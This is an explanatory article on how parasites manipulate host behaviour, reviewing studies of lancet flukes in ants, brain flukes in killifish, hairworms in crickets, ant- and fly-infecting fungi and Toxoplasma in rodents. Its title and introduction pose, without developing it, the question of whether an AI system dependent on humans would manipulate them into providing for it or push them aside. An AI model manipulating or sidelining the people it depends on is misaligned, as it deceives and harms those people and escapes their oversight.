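# How parasites manipulate their hosts, and whether an AI that depends on humans would do the same

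## Parasites, hosts and what counts as manipulation

A parasite is an organism that lives in or on another organism, its host, and feeds at the host's expense. Viruses, bacteria, fungi, worms and insects all include parasitic species. Most parasites damage the host's body, and some also change its behaviour. For example, ants that carry the young of a certain fluke climb blades of grass when the evening cools and clamp on with their jaws. Grazing sheep then swallow the ants, and the fluke can breed inside the sheep. Biologists call this host manipulation, which means that a parasite changes its host's behaviour or appearance in a way that improves the parasite's survival or reproduction.

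The word "manipulation" implies no intention here. On the usual account, flukes that happened to make ants climb grass left more descendants than flukes that did not, so the trait spread. Parasitologists began to suspect such effects in the first half of the twentieth century and began testing them experimentally in the 1970s. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether an AI system that needed people would get them to provide for it, as some parasites do with their hosts, or push them aside.

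### Life cycles and dependence

How a parasite could benefit from altering its host depends on its life cycle. Some parasites need only one host. Others need two or more in a fixed order, including an intermediate host, in which the parasite develops, and a definitive host, in which it matures and reproduces sexually. When the definitive host is a predator, the parasite often reaches it by being eaten along with the intermediate host, which biologists call trophic transmission. Other parasites rely on a vector, an animal such as a mosquito that carries them between hosts by biting and usually survives the transfer. Parasitoids, many of them wasps, grow inside a single host and kill it when they emerge.

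A parasite's fitness is its success at leaving offspring that themselves reproduce. This depends on surviving in the current host, multiplying there and reaching the next host, and failure at any of these can cancel success at the others. A worm that thrives in a freshwater shrimp but can breed only in a duck has a fitness of zero if no duck eats the shrimp.

Parasites also differ in how much they depend on hosts. An obligate parasite cannot complete its life cycle without a host, while a facultative parasite can live without one but exploits a host when it has the chance. The facultative amoeba *Naegleria fowleri* feeds on bacteria in warm fresh water and occasionally infects a swimmer's brain. Many obligate parasites need a host for only part of their lives. Hairworms, for example, grow inside insects and then mate in open water. An obligate parasite may therefore have no further use for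 its current host when it is ready to leave.

### The extended phenotype

An organism's phenotype is the set of traits that its genes help to produce, such as eye colour or body size. In his 1982 book *The Extended Phenotype*, Richard Dawkins argued that it should also include the genes' effects outside the organism's body. In birds, genes that lead to better nests spread for the same reason as genes that lead to better wings. Likewise, the behaviour of an infected animal can be part of the phenotype of the parasite inside it.

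Dawkins offered this as a way of looking at facts that biologists already had, and it left open whether parasite genes change host behaviour in any given case. As late as 2009, Lefèvre, Adamo and colleagues wrote in their review *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* that the field still lacked unequivocal evidence of such a gene.

Two years later, *A Gene for an Extended Phenotype* (Hoover, Grove and colleagues, 2011) identified a gene, *egt*, that a virus uses to change the behaviour of gypsy moth caterpillars. The virus is a baculovirus, one of a family that infects insects. Healthy caterpillars hide from birds by day in the soil or in bark crevices and climb to feed at night, Kelli Hoover explained in a Penn State announcement. Infected caterpillars climb to the treetops and die there, and their bodies liquefy and release virus onto the leaves below, where other caterpillars eat it. The team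 compared the heights at which caterpillars died. Deleting *egt* disrupted the climbing, and *Behavioural manipulation of insect hosts by Baculoviridae* reports that putting the gene back restored it. Because the change was made in the virus, the difference in climbing traced back to viral genes, as Dawkins's idea requires.

According to *High-resolution analysis of baculovirus-induced host manipulation in the domestic silkworm, Bombyx mori*, deleting the gene *egt* reduces climbing in two pairings of virus and caterpillar but does not change behaviour in infections with two other baculoviruses. *Parasitic Manipulation of Host Behaviour*, which studied one of the first two pairings, suggests that the gene works by prolonging the caterpillar's life, because caterpillars infected with the mutant virus die before the time when the others climb. The gene's effect on the host is real either way,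 but it may simply keep the caterpillar alive long enough for something else to make it climb.

### Three explanations for a changed host

An infected animal's odd behaviour does not show that the parasite has gained anything, or that natural selection shaped the change. In the textbook chapter *Behavioral Parasitology*, Wise de Valdez therefore distinguishes behavioural alteration from manipulation. Behavioural alteration is any change that the parasite's presence causes, whoever benefits, while manipulation is a change that benefits the parasite. Any observed alteration has three competing explanations.

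A change in an infected host's behaviour may be a side effect of illness, useful to neither the parasite nor the host. Dawkins called such changes "boring by-products". An animal with a worm filling its body cavity will probably move badly whether or not that helps the worm.

A change in an infected host's behaviour may be the host's own response to the infection. Bumblebees that carry the larvae of parasitoid flies stay outside the hive in the cold, and in experiments the chilled bees lived longer and held fewer fully developed parasites than infected bees at normal temperatures. Houseflies survive a fungal infection longer if they spend at least eight hours at 40 °C soon after catching it. Host responses can also help the parasite by accident. A host that forages more to make up for what its parasite takes will meet more predators. If one of those predators is the parasite's next host,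 the parasite benefits from a behaviour that evolved to limit the harm it causes. Lefèvre and colleagues suggest that some well-known cases are compromises, in which going along with the parasite harms the host less than resisting.

Or it may be an adaptation of the parasite: parasites that caused the change left more offspring, and selection preserved and refined the trait.

The same infection can provide more than one of these. Houseflies in which the heat treatment had failed moved to cooler places, where the fungus grows better.

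### Telling the explanations apart

For some years the third explanation met little challenge. Poulin (2000) recalled that parasitologists liked it partly because it put the parasite "in the driver's seat" of its evolution alongside the host. Robert Poulin, a zoologist at the University of Otago, did much to end this easy acceptance. His 1995 review, *Adaptive changes in the behaviour of parasitized animals*, criticised researchers for applying the label "adaptive" by intuition and set out four conditions for using it.

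The change should be complex, because a coordinated series of acts is much less likely than a simple act to arise by accident. It should show signs of purposive design, meaning a close fit between what the host does and what the parasite's life cycle requires. The case is stronger if similar changes have arisen independently in unrelated lineages, because repeated coincidence is unlikely. There must also be evidence that the change increases the fitness of the parasite or the host. When Poulin checked the published examples against these four conditions, most were simple increases or decreases in something the animal already did, most had no demonstrated gain in fitness, and few met more than two of the conditions.

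In an imaginary case, a small fish carries the larva of a worm that matures in herons. The fish swims slowly, and herons catch it more often than they catch healthy fish. Slowness is too simple a change to meet the complexity criterion. Independent origins are also weak evidence of manipulation here, because infections of all kinds slow animals down, probably just by draining their energy. Slowness helps the worm reach herons, but it also makes the fish easier for pike to catch, and a worm eaten by a pike dies. Slowness therefore improves the worm's transmission only if the extra catches by herons outweigh the extra catches by all other predators.

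That leaves fit to a purpose, where the details could change the verdict. Suppose the fish slowed down only when the larva became able to infect a heron, and until then had been warier than its healthy neighbours. Illness does not usually work like that. Jacquin, Mori and colleagues (2014) report such a reversal in some freshwater shrimp that carry a thorny-headed worm, in *Non-Specific Manipulation of Gammarid Behaviour by P. minutus Parasite Enhances Their Predation*. While the worm is immature, the shrimp hide more and fish eat fewer of them. Once the worm is infective, the shrimp are at increased risk instead. Such timing is some of the best evidence of adaptation, because it matches what the parasite needs and has no obvious connection with how sick the host is.

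Without such timing, the slow fish fits the definition of manipulation only in the sense that the parasite causes the change and benefits from it, and nothing shows that the change evolved because of that benefit.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether sluggishness in infected hosts protects them from predators. Wise de Valdez infected mosquito larvae with mermithid worms, which grow to fill much of the larva's body and kill it when they leave. The infected larvae were less active, which might have helped the worms by making their hosts less likely to attract a predator. But predatory larvae ate infected and uninfected mosquitoes at the same rate, and she concluded that the sluggishness was a side effect. A later study of a different mosquito parasite, a single-celled gregarine, also found that infected larvae were sluggish, but in that study predators ate fewer of them. Wise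 de Valdez suspects the results differ because the gregarine and its host live together in the wild, while her worms, mosquitoes and predators came from laboratory colonies. Her explanation is plausible, but two experiments are too few to confirm it.

Sickness can also affect the measurements. Jacquin and colleagues measured, among other things, how high in the water 70 infected and 70 uninfected shrimp stayed, because infection with the worm *Polymorphus minutus* tends to bring shrimp to the surface, where ducks feed. Twelve infected and two uninfected shrimp never moved and died within hours. The team excluded them because it couldn't tell whether their position was due to altered behaviour or poor health. In the predation tests, mallards ate a disproportionate number of infected shrimp, so infection did increase exposure to a host in which the worm can breed. But the shrimp behaved the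 same way whether the water smelled of mallard or of fish in which the worm cannot breed, which is evidence against a finely tuned response.

Rabies is a textbook case of manipulation, but the evidence reviewed by Lefèvre and colleagues is weaker than that reputation suggests. Aggression and heavy salivation help the virus, which spreads mainly by bites. But infected animals also lose their appetite and coordination, which probably does not help it. About a quarter of human patients develop a paralytic form without aggression, and that form is also common in dogs, even though the canine strain evolved with them. After infection by the same rabid dog, one victim developed the paralytic form and another the furious form. In both forms, the virus spreads through the brain in the same pattern and does not specifically target the regions that govern aggression. The host's own immune reaction may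 cause part of the change in behaviour, through signalling molecules that can make an animal aggressive. So aggression fairly clearly benefits the virus, but it is unclear whether the virus evolved to cause it.

The criteria have two further limits. First, Poulin and Thomas (1999), in *Phenotypic Variability Induced by Parasites*, pointed out that many reported cases rest on comparisons between animals that caught their infections naturally. Such comparisons can get cause and effect backwards, because a bold or careless animal may be more likely to pick up the parasite. Infecting animals at random in the laboratory removes this problem. Second, Poulin wanted to separate true manipulation from by-products that happen to benefit the parasite, but Lefèvre and colleagues report the objection that this is almost impossible. If slowness in fish reliably delivers worms to herons, selection will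 favour worms that slow their fish a little more, and after enough generations there may be no fact that separates the by-product from the adaptation. The demonstrated gain in fitness is the condition that matters most for what a parasite does to its host today, while the other three mainly concern how the effect arose.

### Reaching the next host and living off this one

A parasite can benefit from changes in its host in two ways. The changes may carry the parasite or its offspring to the next host or to the place where it breeds, or they may bring it more food, shelter or protection from its present host. Some authors use "manipulation" only for changes that aid transmission, but Poulin (2013) also counts changes that benefit a parasite's replication. The wider usage is better here, because a parasite that gets its host to feed or guard it has also changed the host's behaviour to its own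 advantage.

The two aims differ in whether the parasite benefits from its host's death. A parasite that travels by predation needs its host to be eaten at the right moment, because that is how it reaches the next host. A parasite that is still growing depends on its host for food and shelter, and usually dies if the host does. The division is not perfectly clean, because a parasite that travels by vector needs its mosquito or sand fly to survive and bite again. Still, a parasite's current aim is a fair guide to whether it will protect its host or expose it.

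The same parasite often serves both aims in turn. Before the baculovirus gene *egt* plays any part in sending caterpillars to the treetops, it produces an enzyme that inactivates their moulting hormone. Caterpillars normally stop eating to moult. *Viral- and fungal-mediated behavioral manipulation of hosts* describes how an infected caterpillar does not moult and so keeps feeding, which gives the virus longer to multiply. The caterpillar grows larger than normal and, according to *Baculoviruses*, yields more than 10 million virus-filled particles per milligram of tissue. The virus gains from its host's death only after this growth. Although it cannot multiply without caterpillars, it kills nearly every one it infects.

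A parasite can also exploit its host without manipulating it. A tapeworm in the gut absorbs food its host has eaten, and the host may behave just as before. The loss can be serious, but the tapeworm hasn't manipulated the host if its behaviour hasn't changed. The harm a parasite does is therefore a poor measure of how much it manipulates its host.

The line between manipulating a host and merely taking its resources is less clear when losing those resources changes the host's behaviour. Young mayflies live in streams, and those that carry mermithid worms take more risks than healthy ones and are eaten by predators more often. This is bad for the worm, which needs the mayfly to reach adulthood. The researchers who studied them suggest that the worm drains the mayfly's reserves, and that the mayfly feeds more to replace them despite the danger. If they are right, the worm gets extra food simply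 because its feeding makes the mayfly hungrier.

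## Worms and fungi that steer a host to the place where they spread

A parasite that manipulates its host to spread usually needs the host to end up in a particular place. A worm that breeds in sheep needs its host to be where sheep graze, and a worm that mates in fresh water needs its host to reach a pond or stream. The life cycle also determines whether the host must arrive alive. A larval worm that spreads when a predator eats its host will die if the host dies first, whereas a fungus can keep growing in a corpse.

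### The lancet fluke in ants

The lancet liver fluke, *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*, sends ants up blades of grass. Flukes, or trematodes, are parasitic flatworms, and nearly all begin life in a snail or another mollusc. Adult lancet flukes live in the bile ducts of sheep, cattle, deer and other grazers, and their eggs leave in the dung, which land snails eat. According to *Chronic Wasting Due to Liver and Rumen Flukes in Sheep*, more than 100 snail species can host the next stage, in which the parasite multiplies asexually for three to four months. The larvae then move to the snail's breathing chamber and leave it in balls of slime, which ants eat.

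Inside the ant, most larvae bore through the wall of the crop, where the ant stores food, and settle in the gaster, the bulbous rear part of its body. There they form hard-walled cysts that can infect a grazer. Usually one larva travels to the head and lodges in the suboesophageal ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells below the gullet that controls the jaws. This larva forms no cyst, and biologists think it gives up its own chance of infecting a grazer to help its relatives in the gaster reach one.

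The ant's behavior then depends on the temperature. In cool air it climbs a plant and locks its jaws onto it, neither feeding nor defending itself. In warm air it lets go, returns to the nest and works like any other ant. Martín-Vega, Garbout and colleagues (2018), in *3D virtual histology at the host/parasite interface*, describe ants in Alberta that bite flower petals on cool evenings and release them the next day if the air passes 18 to 20 °C. In cool weather ants held on for up to seven days. Some marked ants went back to the nest and later returned to the same petal.

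The worm probably benefits when the ant lets go. A deer is unlikely to eat any given stem on any one evening, so the worm needs the ant to survive and climb again on other evenings. A day clamped to a stem in full sun could kill both.

Mornings and evenings are cool, and many grazers feed then, so early observers could not tell whether the ants responded to temperature or to the time of day. Gasque and Fredensborg (2023), in *Expression of trematode-induced zombie-ant behavior is strongly associated with temperature*, separated the two in a Danish forest. On 13 days they counted 1,264 biting wood ants around four nests, with a temperature and humidity logger among them, and they glued numbered tags to 172 of the ants. After accounting for temperature, they detected no effect of time of day. Each extra degree was associated with about 10% lower odds that an ant was biting. Of 30 tagged ants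 that were biting one evening, 29 were in the same place the next morning. Tagged ants also switched between biting and walking more often on days when the temperature varied more. The fitted line gives about one switch a day for a 5-degree range and two for a 15-degree range.

This was an observational study, and temperature alone accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the counts. Its results agree with an earlier laboratory experiment, in which infected ants bit less as the temperature rose and neither light nor humidity had a clear effect. Biting is also firmly linked to infection, since 97 per cent of the 174 biting ants that the researchers dissected carried cysts, while none of 80 ants taken at random from the nests did. But the Danish researchers did not measure how many ants the deer swallowed. They can therefore only infer that biting raises the fluke's transmission,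 though the inference is safe because few grazers would swallow an ant on the forest floor.

How the larva produces the bite is much less certain. Martín-Vega and colleagues scanned the heads of 12 infected and 6 uninfected ants with micro-CT, which builds a three-dimensional image from X-rays taken at many angles. Every ant collected from a flower had at least one larva without a cyst at the front of the ganglion. The team scanned two heads more closely, and in both a larva's sucker was pressed against the nerve tissue. One of these heads held three larvae, and only the foremost touched the tissue. The nerve cells that drive the fast fibres of the jaw-closing muscles branch in the same region, so the larva is well placed to interfere with them. Related flukes that settle elsewhere in the ant brain cause different changes that also expose the ant.

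The larva's position alone can't explain why the ant's grip comes and goes. The team suspects that the larva shifts its contact with the nerve tissue, or releases some chemical, as the temperature changes. But the team collected all its infected ants from flowers, so it can't tell from the scans whether the larva also touches the ganglion while an ant is walking normally. To find out, the team planned to scan infected ants collected before and after they bite.

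### A fluke on the brain of a fish

The worm *Euhaplorchis californiensis* lives in Californian salt marshes and infects a snail, a fish and a bird in turn. Infected birds drop its eggs on the mud, where horn snails eat them. The parasite castrates the snail and releases swimming larvae that enter killifish, which are about as long as a finger. The larvae form cysts on the surface of the fish's brain, often more than a thousand per fish. When a heron or egret eats the fish, the worms mature in the bird.

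In *Altered Behavior of Parasitized Killifish Increases Susceptibility to Predation*, Lafferty and Morris (1996) tested the predation part of this cycle in the field. They first watched 18 infected and 6 uninfected fish in one aquarium, for half an hour each, without knowing which were infected. They counted five behaviors that made a fish easy to see: dashing to the surface, turning a pale flank upwards, contorting, shimmying and jerking forwards. Infected fish averaged 21 of these behaviors in half an hour, and uninfected fish about 5. Among the infected fish, those with more cysts were more conspicuous.

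Lafferty and Morris then built two net pens in a lagoon, each open to the shore on one side, and put the same mixture of fish in both. They covered one pen with bird netting, and saw great egrets, snowy egrets and great blue herons feed in the other. Halfway through, they swapped the fish and the netting between the pens, in case one site was more dangerous than the other. After 20 days they recaptured the survivors.

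| Pen | Infected fish, start | Infected fish, end | Uninfected fish, start | Uninfected fish, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 95 | 91 | 53 | 50 |
| Open to birds | 95 | 44 | 53 | 49 |

After allowing for the few fish that died or escaped under the netting, Lafferty and Morris estimated that birds ate 47 of 91 infected fish and 1 of 50 uninfected fish. They used a simulation to correct for the shrinking number of infected fish left to catch, and estimated that an infected fish had 31 times the risk of being eaten that an uninfected one did. The figure was 10 times if they assumed that birds had taken every missing fish. Lafferty and Kuris (2012) call this perhaps the strongest effect in the literature. Eight other studies found increases between 1.62 and 7.5 times.

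The figure of 31 deserves little weight because it depends on a single uninfected fish. The difference between the groups is too large to be chance, but the infected fish came from one estuary and the uninfected fish from others, and fish from the first estuary might have been worse at avoiding herons. Evidence against this comes from the infected fish, which all came from the same marsh. Birds ate an estimated 37 of the 46 most heavily infected and only 10 of the 45 more lightly infected. Still, every infected fish that the researchers dissected after the aquarium test also carried in its liver a second kind of fluke that matures in birds, and fish with many of one kind tended to have many of the other.

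Infecting fish experimentally could solve this problem, but Lafferty and Morris had tried it without success. *Experimental Infections with Euhaplorchis californiensis and a Small Cyathocotylid Increase Conspicuous Behaviors* (Weinersmith, Nadler and colleagues, 2023) reported a successful attempt some 27 years later. The team hatched killifish from the eggs of a population that lives alongside the fluke and exposed some of them to its larvae 52 times over about seven months, because wild fish also collect their parasites gradually. Other fish received a different fluke, which settles in muscle, and a control group received only seawater. Hidden cameras filmed the tanks, and the people scoring the films did not know which treatment each fish had received.

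Across all measures, the brain fluke increased conspicuous behaviour 1.8 times, so infection causes some of the change. But the effect was weaker and less consistent than in 1996. The total count of conspicuous acts rose only 1.4 times, compared with four times in the earlier study, and few of the individual differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The muscle fluke had at least as large an effect as the brain fluke, increasing conspicuous behaviour 2.5 times overall. A parasite evidently does not have to sit on the brain to make a killifish conspicuous, and other parasites may have caused some of what Lafferty and Morris saw.

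Weinersmith and colleagues have another explanation for the weaker result. In 1996 people stood near the tank and netted fish one by one, which must have frightened the rest, while the cameras in the later study did not disturb the fish. Stress normally raises the activity of serotonin, a chemical messenger, in a fish's brain, and high serotonin activity can make fish freeze. Earlier work found that the brain fluke blunts this rise. Helland-Riise, Vindas and colleagues (2020), in *Brain-encysting trematodes (Euhaplorchis californiensis) decrease raphe serotonergic activity in California killifish*, also found that infected fish had lower serotonin activity in the raphe, a group of brainstem cells that supplies much of the brain's serotonin. On this account, infection makes a calm fish slightly conspicuous, which draws a bird's attention, and then keeps the fish moving when it ought to freeze.

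That would fit the large effect on predation, but the account combines separate findings, and nobody had tested the whole sequence when Weinersmith and colleagues wrote. The mechanism would also be fairly imprecise, since serotonin affects many kinds of behaviour. Lefèvre and colleagues thought this was typical, arguing that parasites rarely adjust single circuits and more often have widespread effects on the brain, a few of which change behaviour to the parasite's benefit.

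Laboratory infections show that the fluke alters killifish behaviour, and the field pens show that birds eat far more of the infected fish. Weinersmith and colleagues did not offer their laboratory-infected fish to birds, which would have connected the two findings.

### A lure in a snail's tentacle

Flukes of the genus *Leucochloridium* also change their host's appearance. Amber snails, small land snails that live in damp places, eat the fluke's eggs in bird droppings. Inside the snail, the parasite grows into a branching mass with swollen sacs full of larvae. These sacs have green or brown bands, push into the snail's tentacles and pulse in the light. To a human observer, each swollen tentacle looks like a crawling caterpillar. A bird that pecks off a sac swallows the larvae, which mature in its gut.

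Popular accounts add that the parasite drives the snail out of the shade and into the light, where birds will see it, a claim that spread widely on little evidence. In *Do Leucochloridium sporocysts manipulate the behaviour of their snail hosts?* (2014), Wesołowska and Wesołowski tested it in a Polish forest. Snails with pulsing sacs stayed in more open and better-lit places than uninfected snails, and higher up on the plants. This supports the popular account, but the snails had caught their infections naturally, so the infected snails' habits may have led to the infection rather than resulted from it. The study also did not measure whether birds ate more of the snails that sat in the open. The evidence that the sacs look like caterpillars to birds is weaker still, because it rests on how they look to humans.

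Biologists have tested a visual lure properly in another fluke, whose larvae settle in coral polyps and make them swell and turn bright pink. The swollen polyps cannot withdraw fully into their cups. In experiments described by Lafferty and Morris, Greta Aeby showed in the laboratory and on the reef that butterflyfish, in which the fluke matures, feed more often on the infected polyps. Infected colonies did better where the fish could eat them, apparently because the coral regrows its lost polyps free of the parasite. So a parasite can expose part of its host to a predator without harming the host as a whole, at least when the host is a colony.

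### Hairworms and the jump into water

Adult hairworms, or nematomorphs, live free in streams and ponds, where they mate and lay eggs. Their larvae form cysts inside young aquatic insects and reach land when those insects grow wings and leave the water. A cricket that eats one of these insects becomes the next host. The worm grows until it fills most of the cricket's body cavity, and it can be several times as long as the cricket. It doesn't need a predator to carry it, but it has to get back to water, and its host lives on land and normally has no reason to swim.

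Crickets and other insects infected with hairworms jump into water, where the worm wriggles out. Frédéric Thomas and colleagues studied this behaviour in a 2002 paper, *Do hairworms (Nematomorpha) manipulate the water seeking behaviour of their terrestrial hosts?* Over two years in the field, they saw nine insect species do it. In the laboratory, infected crickets were more likely than uninfected ones to enter water once they were close to it, but they did not seem to detect it from a distance. The researchers proposed that an infected cricket first wanders erratically, which sooner or later takes it near a stream, and that a separate change then makes it go in.

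These crickets had caught their worms in the wild, so restless crickets may simply have been more likely to become infected. Later work makes this unlikely. Fleur Ponton and colleagues reported in 2011, in *Water-seeking behavior in worm-infected crickets and reversibility of parasitic manipulation*, that infected crickets moved towards light in a way that uninfected crickets did not. Crickets that had already released their worms mostly went back to normal. If the restlessness had come before the infection, it should have continued after the worm left. The attraction to light may also help explain how crickets find water at night, because open water is often the brightest thing in a dark wood, but this explanation is an inference.

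The chemistry is less clear. In a 2006 study of proteins in crickets' heads, David Biron and colleagues found that hairworms produce proteins resembling a family that insects use to build their nervous systems. While the crickets were seeking water, their heads also contained altered amounts of proteins involved in nerve signalling and the daily clock. The researchers could not determine whether these changes caused the behaviour or resulted from it.

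The worm's gain is easier to establish here than for most parasites, because an adult hairworm that emerges on dry ground cannot breed. What happens to the cricket after the worm leaves makes no difference to the worm, and it varies. Poulin and Randhawa (2013), in *Evolution of parasitism along convergent lines*, class hairworms as parasitoids, which almost always kill their hosts on emerging, but Ponton and colleagues note that crickets that escape drowning can live for months afterwards.

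### The fungus that makes ants bite and die

The Danish forest where Gasque and Fredensborg worked also contains a fungus, *Pandora formicae*, that makes ants climb and bite. The researchers told the two infections apart by touching the ants. Those with flukes moved slightly, while those with the fungus did not, since they never let go after biting. Gasque and Fredensborg point out that the lancet fluke cannot survive outside a living ant, while fungal spores can persist in the open, so the death of its host harms a fungus much less.

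The best-known fungi of this kind are *Ophiocordyceps unilateralis* and its close relatives, which infect carpenter ants. A spore sticks to a foraging ant and bores through its outer covering, and fungal cells multiply inside the ant while it carries on working. Eventually the ant leaves its nest and usual trails, wanders through low plants and bites into the underside of a leaf, often on a vein. It dies within hours with its jaws locked. The fungus consumes the body from inside, fixes it to the leaf and grows a stalk out behind the ant's head. New spores fall from this fruiting body to the ground, where other ants may pick them up.

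In the 2009 paper *The Life of a Dead Ant*, Sandra Andersen and colleagues measured where the ants die in a forest in Thailand. The ants nest in the canopy, but the corpses hung about 25 centimetres above the soil, under leaves on the northern side of young trees, where the humidity was about 95 per cent and the temperature was between 20 and 30 °C. When the researchers moved dead ants up into the canopy or down to the forest floor, the fungus did not develop normally. This experiment directly supports the idea that the place of death benefits the parasite, a benefit that is only assumed for most manipulating parasites.

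In a 2011 paper, David Hughes and colleagues followed dying ants in the same forest. The ants wandered at random and had repeated convulsions that made them fall off the plants, which kept them from climbing back to the canopy. Perhaps an ant that keeps falling is simply near the ground when it bites, and so doesn't need to judge a height of 25 centimetres. The timing of the bite is more tightly controlled than the route, with the final bites clustered around noon, when the sun was at its highest. Gasque and Fredensborg cite a comparison of shaded and unshaded ground in another species of the fungus, in which infected ants appeared to move towards light. If light guides the ants, it could explain both the hour and the choice of leaf, but not what makes the jaws close.

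The plant part that infected ants bite also varies in a way that suits the fungus. Raquel Loreto and colleagues compared specimens from around the world in 2018 and found that ants bite leaves in tropical forests and twigs in temperate ones. In temperate forests, leaves fall before the fungus can mature and shed its spores, so a corpse on a leaf would drop too soon. The team's reconstructed family tree suggests that twig-biting evolved from leaf-biting more than once, which would meet one of Poulin's conditions for an adaptation, that similar changes arise independently. Such comparisons can't show how the change happened, but it is hard to explain by sickness alone why ants would bite twigs in one climate and leaves in another.

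The fungus that manipulates ants does not seem to enter their brains. In 2017 Maridel Fredericksen and colleagues took infected ants that had just bitten, cut their bodies into very thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and trained a computer model to tell fungal cells from ant cells. They found fungal cells throughout the body, including in the muscles, where the cells had joined into networks around the fibres, but none in the brain. The team inferred that the fungus controls the ant from outside the brain. Some of the locking of the jaw may happen in the muscle itself, since the jaw muscles of biting ants are extremely contracted and the fungus has penetrated them.

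The imaging does not rule out an effect on the brain, because chemicals can travel where cells do not. Experiments published by Charissa de Bekker and colleagues in 2014 suggest that the fungus reacts to brain tissue. The fungus killed every ant species the team infected, but it changed the behaviour of only those it infects in nature. This is some of the best evidence that the bite is more than a symptom of dying, because only some of the dying ants bit. When the researchers grew the fungus beside the brains of different ant species, it released different mixtures of compounds. Two of the compounds that were more abundant beside the brains of its natural host, guanidinobutyric acid and sphingosine, are linked to neurological disease in humans.

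Gasque and Fredensborg discuss another candidate, the enzyme protein tyrosine phosphatase. The fungus makes more of it during the fatal bite, and a baculovirus enzyme of the same type helps make infected caterpillars run about. They speculate that the lancet fluke may use something similar. All of these remain candidates. If removing one of them from the fungus stopped the bite, as deleting the gene *egt* stopped some caterpillars from climbing, that would be much stronger evidence than the compound's appearance at the right time.

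Ants infected with flukes and ants infected with fungi may also behave alike partly because of something ants already do. Some ants grip vegetation with their jaws while they sleep. Gasque and Fredensborg raise the possibility that unrelated parasites each evolved a way to trigger this old behaviour, in which case the similarity is less surprising. The parasite would only need to trigger the grip in the right place and, for the fungus, prevent the ant from letting go.

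### The fungus that makes flies climb

Researchers have traced much more of the route from infection to behaviour in *Entomophthora muscae*, a fungus that infects flies. Its spores land on a fly and bore through the skin, and the fungus feeds inside for several days. Around sunset on its last day, the fly climbs. It extends its mouthparts, which stick to the surface, raises its wings and dies. During the night, the fungus grows out through the skin and shoots spores into the air. The raised wings leave the abdomen uncovered, and the height should help spores reach flies below, though researchers infer both advantages from the corpse's position.

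Researchers made progress with a strain of the fungus that infects fruit flies, because biologists have bred fruit flies in which they can switch off chosen nerve cells, something they cannot easily do in carpenter ants. In 2018, Carolyn Elya and colleagues described the infection in the laboratory and found fungal cells in the flies' nervous systems within about two days of exposure. Gasque and Fredensborg note that *Ophiocordyceps* and its relatives, by contrast, stay out of the central nervous system while the host lives.

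In 2023, Elya and colleagues filmed infected flies for *Neural mechanisms of parasite-induced summiting behavior* and found that the climbing comes from a burst of walking in the last hours of life. They disabled parts of the fly's nervous system in turn. The burst depended on certain nerve cells in the fly's daily clock, on others that run to the corpora allata, a gland that makes juvenile hormone, and on the gland itself. In climbing flies these parts looked intact, although the fungus had invaded neighbouring regions of the brain. The researchers also injected blood from climbing flies into flies that were not climbing, and the recipients walked more.

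One set of experiments shows that the burst requires the fly's own circuit, and the transfusion shows that something in the blood is enough to start one. The researchers propose that the fungus changes the fly's blood, which then acts on the clock cells and the hormone gland. They have not identified the substance or shown whether it comes from the fungus or from the fly's damaged tissues. Although images show fungal cells inside the brain, the signal that starts the climb may come through the blood. A fungus that stays out of the brain, as *Ophiocordyceps* does, could in principle affect it in the same way.

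### Before the parasite is ready

A larval worm cannot infect a predator until it has finished developing, so it dies if a bird eats its host too early. Selection should therefore favour worms that make their host no easier to catch, or even harder to catch, while they develop, and easier to catch only afterwards. Jacquin and colleagues call the protective phase predation suppression and the later phase predation enhancement.

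Shrimp infected with the thorny-headed worm *Pomphorhynchus laevis*, which matures in fish, hide until the worm is infective. Malaria parasites, which travel by mosquito, may cause a similar switch in behavior. Biting is dangerous for a mosquito because the person may swat it, and mosquitoes carrying a stage that cannot yet infect people bite less persistently.

A single change can also both protect a host from some predators and expose it to others. Shrimp infected with *Polymorphus minutus*, the worm that Jacquin and colleagues studied, gather near the surface. In the river where the team collected them, about 13 per cent of shrimp near the surface carried the worm, against 2 per cent near the bottom. Ducks feed at the surface, where bottom-feeding fish cannot reach the shrimp. A worm that only sent its host upwards would therefore benefit from both effects, without a separate adaptation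 against fish.

Timing may also explain part of the weak result in killifish. Weinersmith and colleagues filmed young fish about 2 centimetres long, while the fish in the 1996 pens averaged 6 centimetres. Several predatory fish in the same marshes can swallow a 2-centimetre killifish, but few can swallow a 6-centimetre one, and the fluke dies in these predators. A fluke that waited to change its host's behaviour until the host had outgrown them would lose fewer larvae, but nobody has compared the same infected fish at both sizes.

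Not every parasite makes its host more cautious before the parasite is ready to spread. The tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus* grows in sticklebacks and matures in birds. *An experimental conflict of interest between parasites reveals the mechanism* reports that sticklebacks with worms too young to infect a bird were never more cautious than uninfected fish, and sometimes took more risks. Once the worms could infect a bird, their hosts resumed feeding sooner and ate more than uninfected fish. But fish infected a month later also began to take more risks, well before their own worms were ready. Hunger could produce that pattern, because these tapeworms take a great deal of energy from the fish, and a hungry fish feeds when a well-fed one would hide.

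## Toxoplasma gondii and the fear of cats

Most well-studied cases of manipulation involve invertebrates or fish. The best-known candidate in mammals is *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite that can infect any warm-blooded animal but reproduces sexually only in cats, wild or domestic. Rats and mice normally avoid the smell of cats, but many infected ones do not, and some approach it. Biologists have repeated this finding many times but disagree about whether the change is specific to cats, what causes it and whether cats eat more rodents as a result.

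### From cat to rat and back

The parasite produces tough capsules called oocysts in a cat's gut, and these leave in the droppings. One infection can yield millions of them, and in cool, moist conditions they survive for months or years, according to *Fallow deer approaching humans are more likely to be seropositive*. An animal that swallows them becomes an intermediate host. The parasite multiplies quickly throughout its body until the immune system responds, then changes into a slow-growing form inside cysts, mostly in muscle and brain, which can last for the rest of the host's life. A cat that eats the animal and its cysts becomes infected, and the cycle begins again.

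*Toxoplasma* can also spread without cats. Any meat-eater can catch it from cysts in its food, and an infected mother can pass it to her young before birth. *Who makes the decisions?* (Webster, 2025) describes a rat colony, descended from six wild rats, that had lived for about three years in an outdoor enclosure that kept cats out. About 35 per cent of the colony had antibodies to the parasite, the same proportion as among wild rats in the surrounding countryside. The parasitologist Joanne Webster thinks most of the infected rats caught it from their mothers, though she couldn't rule out cannibalism, or insects that carried oocysts in.

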